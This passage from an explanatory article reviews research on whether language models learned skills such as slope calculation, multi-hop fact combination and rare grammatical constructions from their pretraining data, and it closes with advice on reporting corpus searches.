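| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

Answers missing from the 5 million passages could explain only part of this result for arithmetic. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a keyword search found the result of at least one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in passages that were not among the most influential. For slopes and equations, the search found only three such results in all, so there may have been few answers to rank.

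Passages showing how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematics, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. The same passages often influenced many questions of one type, whereas the factual questions mostly had different influential passages.

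Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn a general method from documents that apply it, rather than retrieving stored solutions. They acknowledge that their sample of 2.5 billion tokens is a small part of the training data. The models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, although this seems unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers. The responses also came from fine-tuned models, but the ranking covered only pretraining text, so it cannot show what the fine-tuning examples contributed.

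The training text of these models is private, but anyone can search an open corpus for the same kind of passage. For slopes, a reasonable query is "y2 - y1" within 100 tokens of "x2 - x1". Spelling and wording variants matter more here than they do for names, because programmers may leave out the spaces, mathematicians write subscripts as "y_2", and a textbook may use only the phrase "rise over run".

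### Both steps present, but never together

Some tasks combine facts that the corpus states separately. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. To answer by combining facts, a model has to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the 1984 games were in the United States. But her name appears with "United States" on many pages, so a model could give the right answer without using either fact.

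To rule out this shortcut, Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose first and last entities never appear in the same document. They checked this in a proxy corpus of about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections. Because they kept only pairs with no matches, a missed match makes the test too easy. They also searched for the pairs on Google, and the high scores on certain types of question remained. Finally, they discarded questions that a model could still answer with the person's name removed.

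They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions. They counted only cases where the model knew both facts separately, and they required it to answer without writing down the intermediate step. GPT-4o succeeded in 7.6% of these cases, compared with 92.8% when it could reason step by step. The models scored about three times as high on a similar set of questions without the precautions.

The result depended greatly on what linked the two facts. GPT-4o succeeded 84.5% of the time when the link was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but only 5.7% of the time when the link was a year. Only 166 questions have a country as the link, while 6,975 have a year, so the low overall score mostly reflects the questions about years. Yang and colleagues speculate that models see facts about countries more often during training. With an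 open corpus, a researcher could test this by counting the documents that state each of the two facts.

For OLMo, the researchers could check the actual training sequences instead of a proxy. They found 110 questions for which the 7-billion-parameter model knew both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered the combined question correctly at some point in 13 cases, and in 12 of these it had learned the separate facts first. The first and last entities had never appeared in the same sequence, so the model cannot have memorized the combination from one passage. It failed on the other 97 questions, which shows that a model may be unable to combine two facts even when both are in the corpus and it knows each of them.

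### Learning from related patterns

A model can also learn a pattern when the corpus contains no examples of it. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied the English construction in "a beautiful five days", where "a" comes before a plural noun. They detected only 2,448 examples among the 11.5 million sentences and other utterances in their 100-million-word corpus. They trained small models on the full corpus and on a version without those examples.

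For each of 2,027 new phrases, the model passed if it scored the correct version above four altered ones:

- "a five beautiful days"
- "beautiful five days"
- "a five days"
- "a beautiful days"

The models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the time, and those trained without the examples still passed 47% of the time.

Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A model that put the five versions in random order would rank the correct one first 20% of the time, so 20% is the safer baseline. The 47% result is well above both.

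The search for examples may have missed some. In a check by hand, it found 17 of 18, which is compatible with a true recall as low as about 74%. At that rate, more than 800 examples would have remained in the corpus. Another experiment makes it unlikely that leftover examples explain the models' success. Misra and Mahowald replaced the real examples with a scrambled version, as in "five beautiful a days", and tested whether models learned that instead. After seeing thousands of scrambled examples, the models passed the equivalent test only 37% of the time, which is worse than models did on the real construction after the examples found by the search were removed.

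The likely reason is that English has related patterns, such as "a few days is all we need", that also treat a plural as a single quantity. When Misra and Mahowald removed patterns like this as well, the models gave the unseen construction a much lower probability. Removing an equal amount of other text had less effect.

Claims that a skill was absent from pretraining are difficult to support. A researcher can remove or rule out worked examples, but listing every pattern from which a model might generalize is much harder.

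### Adding a task at a known frequency

Researchers can also add a new task to the corpus instead of removing an old one. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* because a task can appear in so many forms that its natural frequency is hard to measure. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into Dolma 1.7 and trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on it.

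Each example had three tokens, two drawn from a set of 100 random tokens and one giving the answer. In the comparison task, the 100 tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to learn which of the two ranked higher. In the other task, each token stood for a number, and the answer was the sum of the two in modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Huang and colleagues used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing, so a model that only memorized the training pairs would fail the test.

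Task frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples in every training batch to one example in every ten batches. Over roughly 50,000 batches, the lowest rate adds up to about 5,000 examples, or one appearance for each training pair. The larger models learned the rare tasks much better than the smaller ones. On modular addition, only larger models trained on the task fairly often learned to solve new pairs.

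Models also learned less well when the gaps between examples were longer. Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but inserted them either one per batch or in groups, with up to 100 examples every 100 batches. They propose that updates from ordinary text overwrite what a small model has just learned about a rare task, while a larger model retains enough to build on the next time. Measurements of the models' gradients support this explanation.

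Researchers cannot predict whether a model has learned a skill from the number of worked examples alone. The size of the model and the spacing of the examples during training also matter. Researchers can check the spacing only if the corpus has a published data order. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the large student may have learned rare skills that its small teacher did not, even if both trained on the same text.

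These tasks were very artificial, however. The models saw only examples of a skill, whereas a real corpus usually contains explanations of it too. The largest model was also small by current standards.

### Component skills and the gain from fine-tuning

If a base model has every component of a skill, fine-tuning might only need to teach it to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tests whether the components are enough to predict a gain from reinforcement learning. The method relies on two measurements of the model before that training:

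- **Full-solution support** is how often the model solves the whole task at least once in a fixed number of attempts, such as 64.
- **Primitive coverage** is how reliably it carries out each component on its own. The score is that of the weakest component, since one missing step can spoil the whole solution.

Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One rotates the string to the left, so 41725 becomes 17254. The other adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0, so 17254 becomes 47254. The test problems required two to four operations and always included both kinds. Three small models first learned different parts of the task from worked examples. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions.

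The table gives the share of single attempts that solved a test problem, before and after reinforcement learning.

| What the model had practised | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, then 300 combined problems | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
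| Both, then 100 combined problems | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, then 300 combined problems | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

In the third row, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, yet two of them gained nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. Gemma also failed every test problem before reinforcement learning, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start improving.

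The component test can also fail. In the second row, the models scored close to zero on the second operation alone but used it correctly in some complete solutions. A low score on a component is so only weak evidence that the model lacks it, just as a failed search is weak evidence that a corpus lacks a fact. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show whether primitive coverage improves predictions beyond full-solution support. The experiments also involve only small models and one artificial task.

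Qu tested models without searching a corpus, but the two methods would work well together. A researcher could count worked examples and explanations of slope in OLMo 2's training text, then test whether the base model can subtract, divide and calculate a whole slope. If the corpus has many complete examples and the model sometimes solves the problem, a gain from fine-tuning is probably elicitation. If the corpus covers only the separate steps and the model never finds a full solution, the fine-tuning examples may have taught it to combine those steps.

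### Reporting a skill search

"The skill was in the corpus" is too vague to be useful, because it could refer to any of the four forms. A better report states which form the researcher looked for, gives the query, and says how many matches a reader or a judge accepted. It also lists the forms that the search did not cover. With invented numbers, a report for the slope task might read:

- **Procedure:** found. In OLMo 2's pretraining mix, 140 of 200 sampled matches for "y2 - y1" within 100 tokens of "x2 - x1" show how to calculate a slope.
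- **Worked examples:** partly searched. No match contains the points from any test question. The search did not cover problems with other numbers.
- **Component skills:** not searched in the corpus. The base model answered 98% of separate subtraction questions and 91% of division questions correctly.
- **Related patterns:** not searched. The corpus may contain the same calculation in problems about speed or prices.
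- **Stages:** pretraining only. Mid-training data, which often includes mathematics problems, was outside the search.

An exact search for the test questions is still worthwhile, although it would miss semantic duplicates. If it finds nothing, researchers should report only that they found no copies of those questions, not that the skill was new to the model. They can justifiably claim that a whole skill was absent only in special cases, such as a task they invented, and even then the corpus may contain the skill's components or something similar.
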